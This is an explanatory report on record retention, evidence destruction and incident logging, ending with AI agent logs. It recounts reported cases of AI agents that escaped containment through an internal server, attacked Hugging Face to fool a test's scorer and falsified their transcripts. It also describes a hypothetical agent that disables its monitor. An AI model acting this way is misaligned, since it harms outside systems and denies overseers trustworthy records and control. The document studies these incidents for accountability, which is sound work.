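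In September 2023, an aircraft at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, had five faulty rivets beside the plug. A contract mechanic for the supplier, Spirit AeroSystems, recorded that he had replaced them, but Boeing's inspectors found the same day that someone had only painted over them. (Spirit said the mechanic had confused the aircraft with another one.) Replacing the rivets properly meant opening the plug. In the log that staff used to coordinate the work, someone warned on 17 September that any removal "needs to [be] written first". The next morning, someone wrote in the log that a mechanic was opening the door. Nobody created a removal record, and the only door-team member with experience of opening plugs was on leave.

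The missing record mattered to safety as well as to the later investigation. It would have listed the steps for putting the plug back, including fitting the bolts, and required an inspection afterwards. Someone closed the plug without the bolts on 19 September. A photograph that workers texted each other that evening, while discussing the cabin interior, shows three of the four bolt positions, all empty. The next day an inspector signed off the rivet job after checking that each listed step had a signature, without looking at the aircraft.

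The NTSB never established who opened or closed the plug. Boeing kept its security video for only 30 days, and the accident happened more than three months after the plug was opened, so any footage of the work was gone. Badge logs showed that five members of the door team were at the fuselage on the morning of the opening, but none of the workers who gave evidence said they knew who had done it. Investigators learned more from the photograph than from the video system, although nobody had taken the photograph as evidence.

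The cockpit audio of the blowout was also lost, because nobody cut the power to the voice recorder in time after landing. The surviving audio begins about 80 minutes after the blowout. Investigators could follow the aircraft's movements from the flight data, but without the audio they could not fully establish why the pilots and cabin crew had such trouble hearing one another. The Board blamed the accident on Boeing's inadequate training, guidance and oversight for parts removals, and found that weak FAA oversight had contributed.

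### What makes a required record work

Boeing already had a rule that covered the door plug, but workers could not easily tell when it applied. The instruction on removals ran to more than 50 pages and contained more exceptions than directions. Staff had been failing to follow it properly for at least ten years. A workable rule has to say when a record is required, in terms simple enough for a tired worker on a night shift to recognise the event.

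The rule should also make one named person responsible for writing each record. At Boeing, the worker who did a removal typically created the record, but not always, so each person could assume that somebody else would. A computer should supply the time, because a date typed in by the author may be false, as Ranbaxy's test dates show. An audit trail gives little protection against editing if the manager whose results it tracks can switch it off.

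Finally, an inspector has to look at the thing the record describes. Boeing's staff caught a false entry within a day by checking the painted rivets themselves, whereas the final sign-off only compared documents with each other. It also helps to inspect without warning. Before the 2006 inspection of Ranbaxy, an FDA memorandum warned that the company had fabricated documents overnight during earlier visits, but the agency still gave it almost three months' notice. Thakur reported that senior managers were stationed at the plants, producing paperwork. Inspectors also need old records. The NTSB recommended that the FAA keep its own audit records for longer than five years so that its staff can recognise recurring faults.

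### One AI release decision

Approving a new model for release would suit a rule of this kind. It is a definite event, it happens far less often than a drug plant finishes a batch, and somebody has to make the decision. Existing AI laws already call for some of the documentation. A rule modelled on drug manufacturing would demand these entries, completed before anyone outside the company gets access:

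- The model: a digital fingerprint of its exact weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), with the tools, instructions and safeguards it will have on release.
- The limits: the test results that would stop the release, which the company enters before testing starts.
- The tests: for each one, the version tested, the person responsible, start and finish times from the computer system, and the full output. Failed and abandoned runs stay in the file, with a reason for any that the company disregards.
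- Later changes: anything that staff altered after testing, and why the earlier results still apply.
- Open problems: every unresolved incident or staff warning, who raised it, who answered and what they answered.
- The review: the name of a reviewer from outside the product team, what she examined herself, and any disagreement in her own words.
- The decision: the approver's name, the time, any conditions, and a statement that he has read the open problems and accepts the remaining risk. Corrections go underneath and leave the original visible.

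The comparison with medicines is imperfect because Priya's tablets have an agreed minimum dose, while experts disagree about which tests show that an AI model is safe. Any list of tests fixed in law would also soon be out of date. The rule could let the company choose the tests, provided it commits to them in advance. The rule would also have to define which updates count as a release, because developers change their models often and a vague definition would recreate Boeing's problem.

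AI is easier to inspect than drugs in one respect, because testing a tablet uses it up, while a developer can keep the exact model and let an inspector rerun the test, with some random variation in the answers. The inspector could also compare the reported test times with the computing cluster's logs to detect any test that staff ran after the release but dated before it.

Ines's manager told her that the release was two weeks away. With the entry for open problems, he would have had to either list her warning and let the approver sign beneath it, or leave it out and help create a false record. If he left it out, the file would look complete, and an inspector would need Ines or the agent transcript to find out what was missing.

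## Retention schedules, legal holds and deletion

An inspector can use the entry for open problems in a release file only if the company still has the file. Companies delete most of what their staff write, usually with software that removes it automatically after a set time. A retention schedule might keep contracts for seven years, emails for two and chat messages for 90 days. Some rules set minimum periods, including European rules for certain AI safety documents. Otherwise a company can lawfully choose its own periods, even very short ones.

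A company's freedom to delete relevant material ends once it should reasonably expect a lawsuit. A letter from a customer's lawyer, a serious accident or a call from a regulator can be enough. American courts developed this duty to preserve evidence through case law. Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which covers lost electronic data, neither changes this duty nor creates a new one (Grimm, 2015).

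The company's lawyers should then issue a legal hold. They identify who may have relevant material, tell those people in writing to keep it, and have the IT department stop automatic deletion for their accounts. A written notice alone isn't enough, because automatic deletion can remove messages before employees save them. Lawyers also have to check that people comply. In *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg*, an influential discrimination case, bank employees deleted emails after lawyers had told them to keep everything relevant. The judge told jurors they could assume the lost emails would have hurt the bank, and in 2005 they awarded Laura Zubulake $29 million.

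If a lawsuit follows, technicians copy the material, lawyers remove anything irrelevant or privileged, and the other side receives the rest. This review can keep evidence from outsiders even though nobody has deleted it. In the New York litigation over how OpenAI trained ChatGPT, personal lawyers for Sam Altman and Greg Brockman reviewed the two executives' text messages for private matters before OpenAI's outside lawyers decided what was relevant. News publishers complained that this led OpenAI to withhold and black out too much. Magistrate Judge Wang (2025) granted part of their request for a new search and rejected OpenAI's similar complaint about the *Daily News*.

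### What a judge can do about lost messages

Rule 37(e) took its present form in December 2015. Appeals courts had disagreed about how badly a party had to behave before a judge could punish it, and companies were spending heavily to be safe under the strictest standard, according to the rules committee's commentary, which e-Discovery Team reproduces. A judge now works through five questions:

1. Did the party have a duty to preserve the information? If not, the rule allows no sanction.
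2. Did it fail to take reasonable steps? As JD Supra's *The Rules of Preservation* explains, these need not be perfect. A company that took sensible care and lost a server in a flood has not broken the rule.
3. Is the information impossible to restore or replace? If the recipient still has a copy, the matter usually ends there.
4. Did the loss harm the other side's case? If so, the judge may order measures "no greater than necessary to cure the prejudice", such as letting the other side present evidence of the loss.
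5. Did the party intend to deprive the other side of the information? Only then may the judge presume that it was unfavourable, tell the jury that it may or must presume so, or decide the whole case against the party that lost it.

Carelessness, even gross carelessness, does not justify the sanctions in the fifth step.

Suppose chats at Ines's company are deleted after 24 hours. On Monday at 11 p.m. she posts her warning that the agent has switched off its monitor. The agent has also corrupted a customer's database, but nobody at the company knows that yet. At 9 a.m. on Wednesday, a state agency calls to say it will investigate and mentions that the customer has lost $4 million. The company should now expect a lawsuit as well.

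Ines's warning disappeared at 11 p.m. on Tuesday, ten hours before the call. The company probably had no duty to keep it, so the customer gets no remedy for its deletion. At the time of the call, everything written since 9 a.m. on Tuesday still exists, including a long argument about whether to stop using the model. An IT engineer could save it all by changing one setting, but the lawyers send round a notice on Thursday and nobody changes the setting until 9 a.m. the following Monday. By then the oldest surviving message dates from 9 a.m. on Sunday, and the company has lost five days of messages it could have kept.

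When the customer sues, the judge will find that the duty began with Wednesday's call and that sending a notice without changing the setting was not a reasonable step. If Ines took screenshots of the argument, they may replace what was lost. If she didn't, and the messages concerned the fault, the loss has probably harmed the customer's case, and the judge can let the jury hear about the deletion. Any harsher penalty depends on why the setting stayed on. If the IT department overlooked a ticket, the judge can go no further, but if the head of legal wrote "leave it until they've stopped talking about this", the company could lose the case outright.

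The most important message in this example was deleted without any breach of Rule 37(e). The rule doesn't penalise a company for choosing a 24-hour timer, and the shorter the timer, the more evidence will be gone before any duty to preserve it arises. The rule also applies only to lawsuits in federal court. An agency running its own investigation has to rely on its own powers or on the criminal law against obstruction.

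### Enron and Arthur Andersen

The case of Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms until 2002, shaped much of that criminal law. Andersen audited Enron, a Houston energy company that had hidden large debts. The firm's policy was to keep a central file of final working papers and throw away drafts and notes. According to Mondaq's *Arthur Andersen’s Victory*, prosecutors later showed that many employees had never heard of the policy and that the Enron team followed it inconsistently.

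On 12 October 2001, as suspicion of Enron's accounts grew, Nancy Temple, a lawyer at its auditor, Arthur Andersen, suggested reminding the audit team about the firm's document retention policy. She wrote in an email that it would be "helpful to make sure that we have complied" with it. LawFuel's *Did Arthur Andersen take a bad rap for tossing documents* describes the email as one any company lawyer might have sent. Four days later Enron announced a quarterly loss of more than $600 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, wrote to Enron the next day, and Andersen had a copy of the letter by 19 October. On 23 October David Duncan, the partner in charge of the audit, told his staff to follow the policy. They shredded paper and deleted files for more than two weeks. The SEC served a subpoena on 8 November, and Duncan's assistant told everyone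 to stop the next day.

The government estimated that Andersen had destroyed two tons of Enron papers, according to Mid-Atlantic Health Law Topics' *Thumbs Up To Document Retention Policies In Arthur Andersen*. In June 2002 a Houston jury convicted the firm of corruptly persuading its employees to withhold documents from an official proceeding. Jurors said afterwards that they had relied less on the shredding than on another of Temple's emails, in which she suggested changes to a memo about Enron's results. Andersen, which had employed about 85,000 people, had been losing clients since the indictment, and it stopped auditing public companies after the verdict.

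An appeals court upheld the conviction in 2004, but the Supreme Court unanimously reversed it on 31 May 2005. The trial judge had told jurors that they could convict even if Andersen honestly believed its conduct was lawful. Chief Justice Rehnquist found it "striking how little culpability the instructions required". Prosecutors had to show that the firm knew it was doing wrong and had a particular proceeding in mind, as Mondaq's *The Supreme Court’s Decision in Arthur Andersen LLP v. United States* explains. The Court did not find Andersen innocent. It accepted that companies write retention policies partly to keep information from others, including the government, and that managers may normally tell staff to follow them.

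Congress had not waited for the appeal. Section 802 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which became law in July 2002, created a new crime of knowingly destroying or falsifying a record in order to obstruct a federal investigation or the proper handling of any matter within a federal agency's jurisdiction. The maximum sentence is 20 years. The new crime covers destruction "in relation to or contemplation of" such a matter, so shredding before the subpoena arrives is no defence. Mondaq's *Supreme Court Reverses Criminal Conviction of Arthur Andersen for Destroying Documents* thought the wording still left some doubt about whether an investigation must exist. The section also made auditors keep their working papers for five years. (Elsewhere, the Act required the audit committees of listed companies to set up a channel for complaints about accounting.)

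An AI company could be prosecuted under section 802 if its staff delete test results because they expect a federal agency to ask for them. Prosecutors would still have to prove what the staff intended, which is difficult if software deleted the results automatically on a schedule.

### Banks and private messaging apps

Financial regulators have an easier task because, like drug inspectors, they can punish a firm just for failing to keep a record. American brokers must keep messages about their business for at least three years. By the late 2010s many bankers were discussing business by text and WhatsApp on their own phones, and their employers kept no copies. In December 2021 JPMorgan's brokerage arm agreed to pay $200 million to the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives. Some of the managers responsible for enforcing the rule had been breaking it.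 In September 2022 a group of large Wall Street firms paid another $1.8 billion. By the end of 2024 the two regulators had imposed more than $3 billion in penalties. According to *Ephemerality and Managing Records in the Age of AI* (Ramsden and Loring, 2026), another 12 firms agreed in January 2025 to pay the SEC $63.1 million.

SEC commissioners Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda objected in 2024 that no firm could achieve perfect compliance. Since Paul Atkins became chairman in April 2025, the SEC has put more emphasis on fraud that harms investors, but firms must still keep the messages. Qatalyst Partners paid no penalty in 2024 because it found the problem itself, reported it and fixed it. Waiving the penalty in such cases is probably a better model for other industries than the size of the fines.

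### Google's 24-hour chats

Google had no comparable rule to follow. In 2008, when it was facing several lawsuits and investigations, it set its internal chat system not to save conversations by default. One-to-one chats were deleted after 24 hours unless an employee turned the history on. Google kept that default for years after it had a duty to preserve evidence in several antitrust cases. It let employees under a legal hold decide which chats to save, and many saved none. In 2021 its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, asked in a group chat whether they could turn the history off, then tried to delete the request. Google changed the setting for employees under a hold in February 2023.

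Three federal judges criticised this conduct, and one of them penalised Google for it. Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, had sued Google over its app store. In March 2023 Judge James Donato found that Google had intended to keep the chats out of the litigation and ordered it to pay some of Epic's legal costs. That December he told jurors they could infer that the lost chats would have been unfavourable to Google. The jury found for Epic on every count. In the Justice Department's search case, Judge Amit Mehta ruled against Google in August 2024 but imposed no sanction for the chats, because a sanction would not have changed his conclusions about liability. He warned that a company that leaves preservation to its employees "does so at its own peril". Judge Leonie Brinkema, who ruled against Google over advertising technology in April 2025, said that its conduct might well deserve sanctions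 but that she didn't need them to reach her decision.

The judges differed mainly because Donato had a jury, which needed to know what to make of a gap in the evidence, while Mehta and Brinkema decided the facts themselves and found enough in the documents that survived. Their approach is sensible for deciding a case but does little to deter deletion, because a company that destroys the decisive message may win, and one that loses anyway faces no extra penalty for the deletion. In January 2024 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission rewrote their standard letters to companies under investigation to explicitly cover disappearing messages.

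A court order to preserve messages can also come too late. In March 2025 senior American officials discussed strikes on Yemen in a group on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, and several had set their messages to delete automatically. A judge ordered the officials to preserve what remained but declined to make them try to recover deleted messages (Michigan Public, 2025). In May 2026 another judge told officials at the Federal Emergency Management Agency to keep their Signal chats (Rothauser, 2026).

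### Accusations between AI companies

xAI and its sister company X sued Apple and OpenAI in August 2025, claiming that the use of ChatGPT in iPhones harmed competition. In a brief of 2 February 2026, OpenAI (2026) accused xAI of "systematic and intentional destruction" of evidence. It relied on a sworn statement by xAI's former chief financial officer, who worked there from April to July 2025. He said that disappearing messages were the default way to communicate, that senior leaders did business almost entirely on Signal, and that Elon Musk set his messages to him to delete within a week. The more sensitive the subject, the sooner executives' messages vanished. He did not recall anyone telling him to preserve documents, although xAI was already in litigation with OpenAI.

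This is one side's account, and its main witness now works for OpenAI. OpenAI's brief says the duty to preserve messages began in June 2024, when Musk used X to attack the company's deal with Apple. That date seems early, because anger about a deal isn't necessarily a plan to sue over it. OpenAI's argument is stronger for the weeks before August 2025, because a company preparing a lawsuit can hardly say it didn't expect one. When OpenAI formally asked about disappearing messages, xAI said it was not aware of any relevant ones, an answer one would expect whether or not they had existed. OpenAI asked the court to ban xAI from using disappearing messages for business and to appoint a forensic inspector. By September 2026, X and xAI, now called SpaceXAI, had resolved their claims against Apple, but the case against OpenAI continued (Katz (2026), in *Elon Musk’s X, SpaceXAI Resolve Apple Antitrust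 Claims*).

Apple has made a similar accusation against OpenAI, which it is suing for stealing trade secrets. On 31 August 2026, Apple told the court that OpenAI was actively destroying evidence, and that Chang Liu, an engineer who had left Apple for OpenAI in January, had used a confidential circuit diagram in his new job. Apple also alleges that Liu told a colleague to destroy evidence (The Straits Times, 2026, *Apple says OpenAI is destroying evidence in trade secrets case*). OpenAI called the dispute "a mess of Apple's own making" (Welch, 2026, *Apple Accuses OpenAI of Destroying Evidence in Exchange of Barbs*).

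None of these disputes is about safety. But if xAI's executives did discuss Grok's performance in messages that disappeared within a week, an agency investigating a dangerous fault in Grok would find the same messages missing. It would also be at a disadvantage because it would not have been in litigation with xAI at the time.

### ChatGPT's logs and the deleted books

The largest preservation dispute in AI concerns customers' conversations. *The New York Times* sued OpenAI in December 2023 over the use of its articles, and other publishers joined it. The plaintiffs wanted to know how often ChatGPT reproduced their work. OpenAI normally erased a conversation within 30 days of a user deleting it. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to keep all output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including those users had asked it to erase. The order covered free and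 ordinary paid accounts but not ChatGPT Enterprise.

OpenAI objected that the preservation order would force it to break its promises to users, who tell ChatGPT about their health, marriages and work. On 26 June 2025, Judge Sidney Stein refused to lift the order. He thought one could infer that some users would delete chats because they were using ChatGPT to infringe copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025). If so, the surviving chats would understate the infringement. The parties later agreed to end the general duty to preserve chats as of 26 September, though OpenAI had to keep those it had already saved.

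The privacy objection was strong because the order covered a vast number of people who had nothing to do with the case, and the publishers only needed to measure how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles. They eventually accepted a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. If ChatGPT reproduced an article in one conversation in 10,000, a random sample of that size would contain about 2,000 examples. Keeping a random sample of the chats users deleted would have addressed Stein's worry and still allowed nearly all of those chats to be erased.

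In July 2026 the publishers asked for sanctions against OpenAI, which a lawyer for the *Daily News* accused of "hiding and destroying evidence" (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*). They said OpenAI had denied for two years that it could search its training data and logs for their articles. In April an OpenAI engineer had testified otherwise. According to a Ukrainian report (Syzov, 2026), the publishers say his testimony revealed that OpenAI had assembled 78 million anonymised conversations before they sued and had used them to look for infringement. They also allege that OpenAI deleted billions of outputs in breach of the preservation order, and that it blacked out so much of the 20 million sample that it was unusable. If the testimony is as they describe it, OpenAI's argument about the burden of searching looks much weaker, since it had already done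 some of the work for its own purposes.

Authors suing OpenAI in the same litigation are interested in a deletion that predates these lawsuits. OpenAI had downloaded many books from Library Genesis, a website of pirated copies, and erased the two resulting datasets in mid-2022. It first said it had erased them because it no longer used them, then withdrew that explanation and claimed that its reasons were privileged. In November 2025 Wang ordered it to hand over internal messages about the deletion, including some from a Slack channel once called "excise-libgen". She found that most of them neither sought nor gave legal advice, and that OpenAI could not rely on its good faith while withholding the evidence of it. OpenAI said it disagreed and would appeal.

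OpenAI's reason for deleting its datasets of pirated books matters because it could show whether staff knew the copies were illegal. Deletion is not suspicious in itself, and most authors would want a company to delete pirated copies. But if staff knew the copies were illegal, a jury could find the infringement wilful, which raises the maximum award from $30,000 to $150,000 for each book. Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion in a similar case. The datasets are gone, so the internal messages are the best remaining evidence of why OpenAI deleted them.

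### The opioid archive

Most of what companies hand over in a lawsuit stays confidential, but some settlements have required them to publish it. The 1998 tobacco settlement did, and the University of California, San Francisco put the documents online. In 2021 the university and Johns Hopkins University opened a similar archive, which now holds millions of emails, sales plans and other records from companies that made, distributed and promoted opioid painkillers. Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin, has agreed to release more than 30 million documents as part of its bankruptcy plan.

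Journalists and researchers can search such an archive for things the original lawyers had no reason to pursue. In 2022 *The Washington Post* used 1.4 million documents from Mallinckrodt, another opioid maker, to identify the 239 doctors and other prescribers whom the company ranked as its best in 2013. More than a quarter of them were later convicted of crimes related to their practice, lost their licences at least temporarily, or paid fines over alleged wrongdoing. No single email would have shown this, so the *Post* had to compare the company's own rankings with public disciplinary records.

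Records released in Purdue's bankruptcy also revealed an attempt to destroy documents. In 2018 Martin Elling, a partner at the consulting firm McKinsey who had advised Purdue, asked a colleague whether they should do anything besides "eliminating all our documents and emails". He later emailed himself a reminder to delete old Purdue files from his laptop. Prosecutors charged him with the crime that section 802 created. He pleaded guilty in January 2025 and received six months in prison.

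Purdue had launched OxyContin in 1996, so the documents, as with tobacco, came out too late to prevent the harm. An archive is more useful for assigning responsibility and writing better rules than for preventing harm.

### How much to keep

Companies have good reasons not to keep everything. Gross argued in *A Safe Harbor from Spoliation Sanctions* that, before the 2015 rule, the threat of sanctions pushed them into expensive over-preservation. Microsoft told the rules committee in 2011 that in an average case it preserved about 48 million pages, of which 142, or about one in 340,000, became exhibits.

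Most of this expense comes from lawyers reading documents. Text is cheap to store. If 5,000 employees each sent 100 messages a day, averaging a kilobyte, they would produce about 180 gigabytes a year, which costs a few dollars a month to store. Storage cost is therefore a poor reason to delete an engineer's warning after 24 hours. AI agents generate far more text than people do, so the cost of keeping their transcripts should be considered separately.

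Privacy is a better reason to delete records, though it applies unevenly. European law forbids companies to keep personal data for longer than they need it and gives people a right to have it erased, with an exception for data needed in legal claims. ChatGPT's users have a strong interest in deletion, while employees discussing a model's safety at work have a weaker one. The company can reduce the intrusion on employees by keeping the channels where they discuss tests, incidents and releases and letting social channels expire, although some warnings will be posted in the social channels and lost.

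Security is a reason both to delete old messages and to keep them. Hackers who broke into Sony Pictures in 2014 published thousands of emails from executives, and messages at a frontier developer may describe unpatched flaws or ways around a model's safeguards. The developer can encrypt old messages, limit who may open them and log each time someone does. Deleting them would also protect against theft, but the developer would lose its record of past faults.

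Ramsden and Loring accept that deletion is often right, but advise companies to decide in advance what to keep and to test whether they can suspend deletion. A frontier developer could run such a test by issuing a mock hold for one team and checking the next day whether any of the team's messages had been deleted.

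## Logs of what AI systems did

The agent at Ines's company switched off its monitor at night, when nobody was watching. Anyone who wants to know what happened in those minutes has to start from records that software made.

The agent transcript is the fullest log of what an AI system did. The tools the agent uses also record its requests, and network equipment records which outside machines it contacted. The company also has records of how it trained and tested the model, alerts from its monitoring software, and approvals, such as an engineer's message allowing a test to continue.

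Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, worked out what an investigator would need from such material. They adapted methods from aviation and other industries that trace an accident back through a chain of causes. In Ines's case, training might have rewarded the model for removing obstacles. A web page might have contained a hidden instruction to stop the monitor. Or the agent might have mistaken the monitor for a program that had crashed. Each explanation calls for a different repair, and an investigator needs different records to test it:

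- Agent transcripts: everything that went into and came out of the model and the software around it, with times and identifiers for the session and the model version. A hidden instruction would show up here, and so might a misreading.
- Tool and network logs: what each tool allowed the agent to do, how the agent got access, and what state the tool was in before and afterwards. A transcript can lack these details. For example, pictures of a browser window won't show what the user agreed to in an earlier session.
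- Training and evaluation records: the data, feedback and methods behind the model, and a log of what changed in each version. The investigator may also need the same model with the same settings, to run the episode again.
- Monitoring alerts: what set off the alert, when, and who received it.
- Human approvals: who let the agent go ahead, what that person had seen, and why. Ezell and colleagues say little about these beyond asking whose credentials the agent used, but an agency judging the company's conduct would probably want them most.

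In 2025, researchers showed that a malicious email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant reveal confidential data, and Microsoft fixed the fault. Ezell and colleagues point out that the public notices described what had happened but left out the logs and reasoning that would explain why Copilot complied. Outsiders therefore couldn't judge whether the fix was adequate.

One recommendation is that companies store complete logs for a default period and extend that period if an investigation begins. Companies could keep logs longer for agents that can spend money or that handle information about weapons, even if nobody has reported a problem.

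### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other companies and researchers. On 16 July 2026, it disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it earlier that week (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI, a customer, asked the next day whether the attack had affected its data. On 20 July, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents had carried out the attack.

According to the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August, the agents had been taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit software flaws. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had solved, some of which were probably impossible. Agents that were stuck looked for other ways to pass. They began leaving each other messages on an internal server that supplied software packages, and used flaws in that server to reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging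 Face's production systems.

OpenAI's staff had already seen several warning signs. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the package server as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run could continue. On 5 July, after the server had failed, responders investigating another alert found that someone or something had taken administrator control of it. They took the server offline, but the incident managers did not understand why the message board mattered, and cyber tests resumed on 7 July.

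The alert that finally led to the discovery came on 19 July and concerned different activity, inside OpenAI's own systems. While investigating it, responders found Hugging Face passwords among files that the agents had stored with another company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the passwords after the break-in to its systems, and that it had also found the name of OpenAI's server in its investigation. With only its own logs, OpenAI might have taken much longer to make the connection.

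OpenAI estimates in hindsight that its current monitoring, which reads models' written reasoning, would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in. In the 27 June failure, the alert did reach people, but they let the test go on. OpenAI now expects staff who receive a severe alert to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

OpenAI kept a lot of evidence. It preserved the failed server's storage on 5 July, copied the later message board on 20 July, and had transcripts of the agents' runs that included their reasoning. It also locked away the research model that did most of the hacking. But parts of the transcripts were missing, and they gave only approximate start and end times. They had no times for individual actions, though a drug inspector would have required one on Priya's test result.

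### What the outside investigators could see

OpenAI invited two METR employees, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to examine the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms in unusual detail. The three spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They read or searched about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files, and spoke with nine researchers in some depth. OpenAI set the period to be examined as 26 June to 13 July, though nearly all the material dated from 7 July or later. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits.

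OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report except the general scope and terms of the work. It allowed 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, while METR's private version had over 100. METR said that, apart from the cuts it describes, OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions.

The investigators originally planned to stay for two days. By their second visit they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected. To test whether these were enough, they took 15 messages about the attack from the message board and looked for the agents that had written them. They found only three. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample, estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity, and invited them back to study about 1,200 transcripts, some of which they already had. This time they sampled 100 messages of all kinds, found the exact action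 behind 93 of them and identified a likely author for six more. An outsider can use this method whenever there are two separate records of the same events, but it only helped here because OpenAI agreed to supply more transcripts.

METR concluded that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Roughly 95% of those involved ran on the internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells. The agents already had a way to produce the answers to their tasks, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Their reasoning shows they recognised this as outside their instructions.

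METR also found that agents had falsified small parts of at least 96 of the transcripts. OpenAI wrote in its report, which METR did not see before publication, that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors read. Both statements can be true if OpenAI missed these cases or if its graders and monitors read logs other than these transcripts, but neither report establishes which is the case.

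METR couldn't rule out that it had missed subtler falsification, or that the message board had changed before OpenAI copied it. It also did not know why so many agents had stopped at once early on 12 July. Most transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the investigators gave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The model overlooked a large amount of data for one chart, reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts, and often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying. METR saw no sign that the model had lied but was not confident that it would have noticed.

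### The argument over scope

On 9 September, Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) wrote to Altman that OpenAI seemed to have restricted the audit. He cited a *New York Times* report that the company had dictated the audit's terms and supplied data on only one week. He also cited researchers who had since found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website, from agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. He asked whether OpenAI had refused METR and Redwood anything, whether they had seen the logs for the whole episode, and when the board's safety committee had learned of it. He wanted answers by 24 September, along with a list of every incident in which OpenAI's agents had escaped containment and acted without authorisation.

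On 31 August, OpenAI had answered an earlier letter, from Representative Greg Casar, by referring him to its published reports, its conference presentation and METR's findings. Casar called this insufficient because he had asked for the logs themselves. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI had also not published the exact instructions it gave the agents.

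METR's own account supports much of the criticism. The agreed period left out the message boards that agents had used since May and the intrusion into OpenAI's infrastructure that continued until 19 July. The investigators could not examine how the behaviour arose in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern. They also had no access to the main model, so they couldn't rerun it to test their explanations.

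The limit on subject matter was probably more serious than the limit on dates. The alert of 27 June fell within the agreed period, but the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the quality of its own investigation were out of scope. The report therefore has useful information about what 700 agents did, but almost none about why the staff on call let the test continue. An agency would need to know why they did so to decide whether the company had been careless.

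In OpenAI's defence, few companies have shown outsiders anything comparable. METR's (2025) review of how OpenAI had tested whether criminals could misuse one of its open models was narrow in scope, and OpenAI had the right to approve the published text. In 2026 OpenAI gave investigators more than a thousand unredacted transcripts while its own investigation was still under way, and twice let them come back for more. METR called this an "excellent precedent". The blogger thezvi (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, thought OpenAI's report mostly confirmed what people already knew and found METR's much more revealing.

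METR did not want to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and it acknowledged that this affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. An investigator who needs the company's permission to return will always feel some of this pressure. One of the researchers in OpenAI's disputed October dismissals had dealt with METR. Two commentators quoted by Common Dreams, Arnold and Llerena, made a similar point when they called for a federal body that could compel evidence, as the NTSB does after air accidents. According to The Decoder, METR has asked AI companies to log such incidents systematically and open the most serious ones to deeper investigation.

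### Logs that reveal tampering

The agents had administrator access to the package server by 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the message board. METR thought it unlikely that the agents had significantly changed old messages, but could not be certain. A tamper-evident log could have shown whether the messages had been changed.

Such a log relies on a hash function, a calculation that turns any text into a short fingerprint. Changing one letter of the text gives a completely different fingerprint, and finding another text with the same fingerprint is practically impossible. In a hash chain, the computer calculates each entry's fingerprint from its text together with the fingerprint of the entry before, so that h₃ = H(entry 3, h₂). Here is the night at Ines's company as a chain of three entries, with invented fingerprints much shorter than real ones:

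| Entry | Text | Previous fingerprint | Own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23:01, agent stops the monitor | none | 4f2a |
| 2 | 23:04, alert reaches the engineer on call | 4f2a | 91c7 |
| 3 | 23:10, engineer lets the agent continue | 91c7 | d03e |

Suppose the engineer later changes 23:04 to 23:40, so that he seems to have decided before the alert arrived. The second entry's fingerprint becomes 5b60, but the third entry still contains 91c7, and anyone who checks the chain will see that the two don't match. Deleting or moving the second entry would also break the chain.

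If the engineer controlled the whole log, he could get round this by recalculating the third entry as well. Its fingerprint would become e81d, and the chain would be consistent again. Only someone who had kept the original fingerprint, d03e, could tell that anything had changed. A company could therefore send its latest fingerprint to a regulator or an auditor every hour, which would leave it at most an hour to rewrite an entry unnoticed. It could do this without revealing trade secrets, because the fingerprint doesn't disclose the contents of the log. But nobody can reconstruct a lost entry from a fingerprint, so recovering one requires a full copy, stored where neither the agents nor the people they work for can alter it.

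A hash chain can't show that an entry was true when someone wrote it, or reveal an event that nobody logged. Ranbaxy's staff could have entered their invented test dates in an intact hash chain, and an inspector would still have needed outside evidence to show that the dates were false.

### Reasoning that people cannot read

METR could explain why the agents attacked Hugging Face because the models had written out their reasoning in more or less ordinary English, though some passages were so compressed that METR marked its paraphrases as uncertain. Ezell and colleagues caution that written reasoning doesn't always accurately describe how a model reached its answer. It is still often the best evidence of what an agent was trying to do.

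OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, eight days after publishing its report on the break-in. According to Blumenthal, the company disclosed that the new model was "less monitorable" than earlier ones. In his letter, he asks about technical changes called "opaque recurrence" and "recurrent depth". In a model with recurrent depth, data passes through the same layers several times before the model produces its next word. The model can therefore do more of its computation in internal numbers that nobody can read directly.

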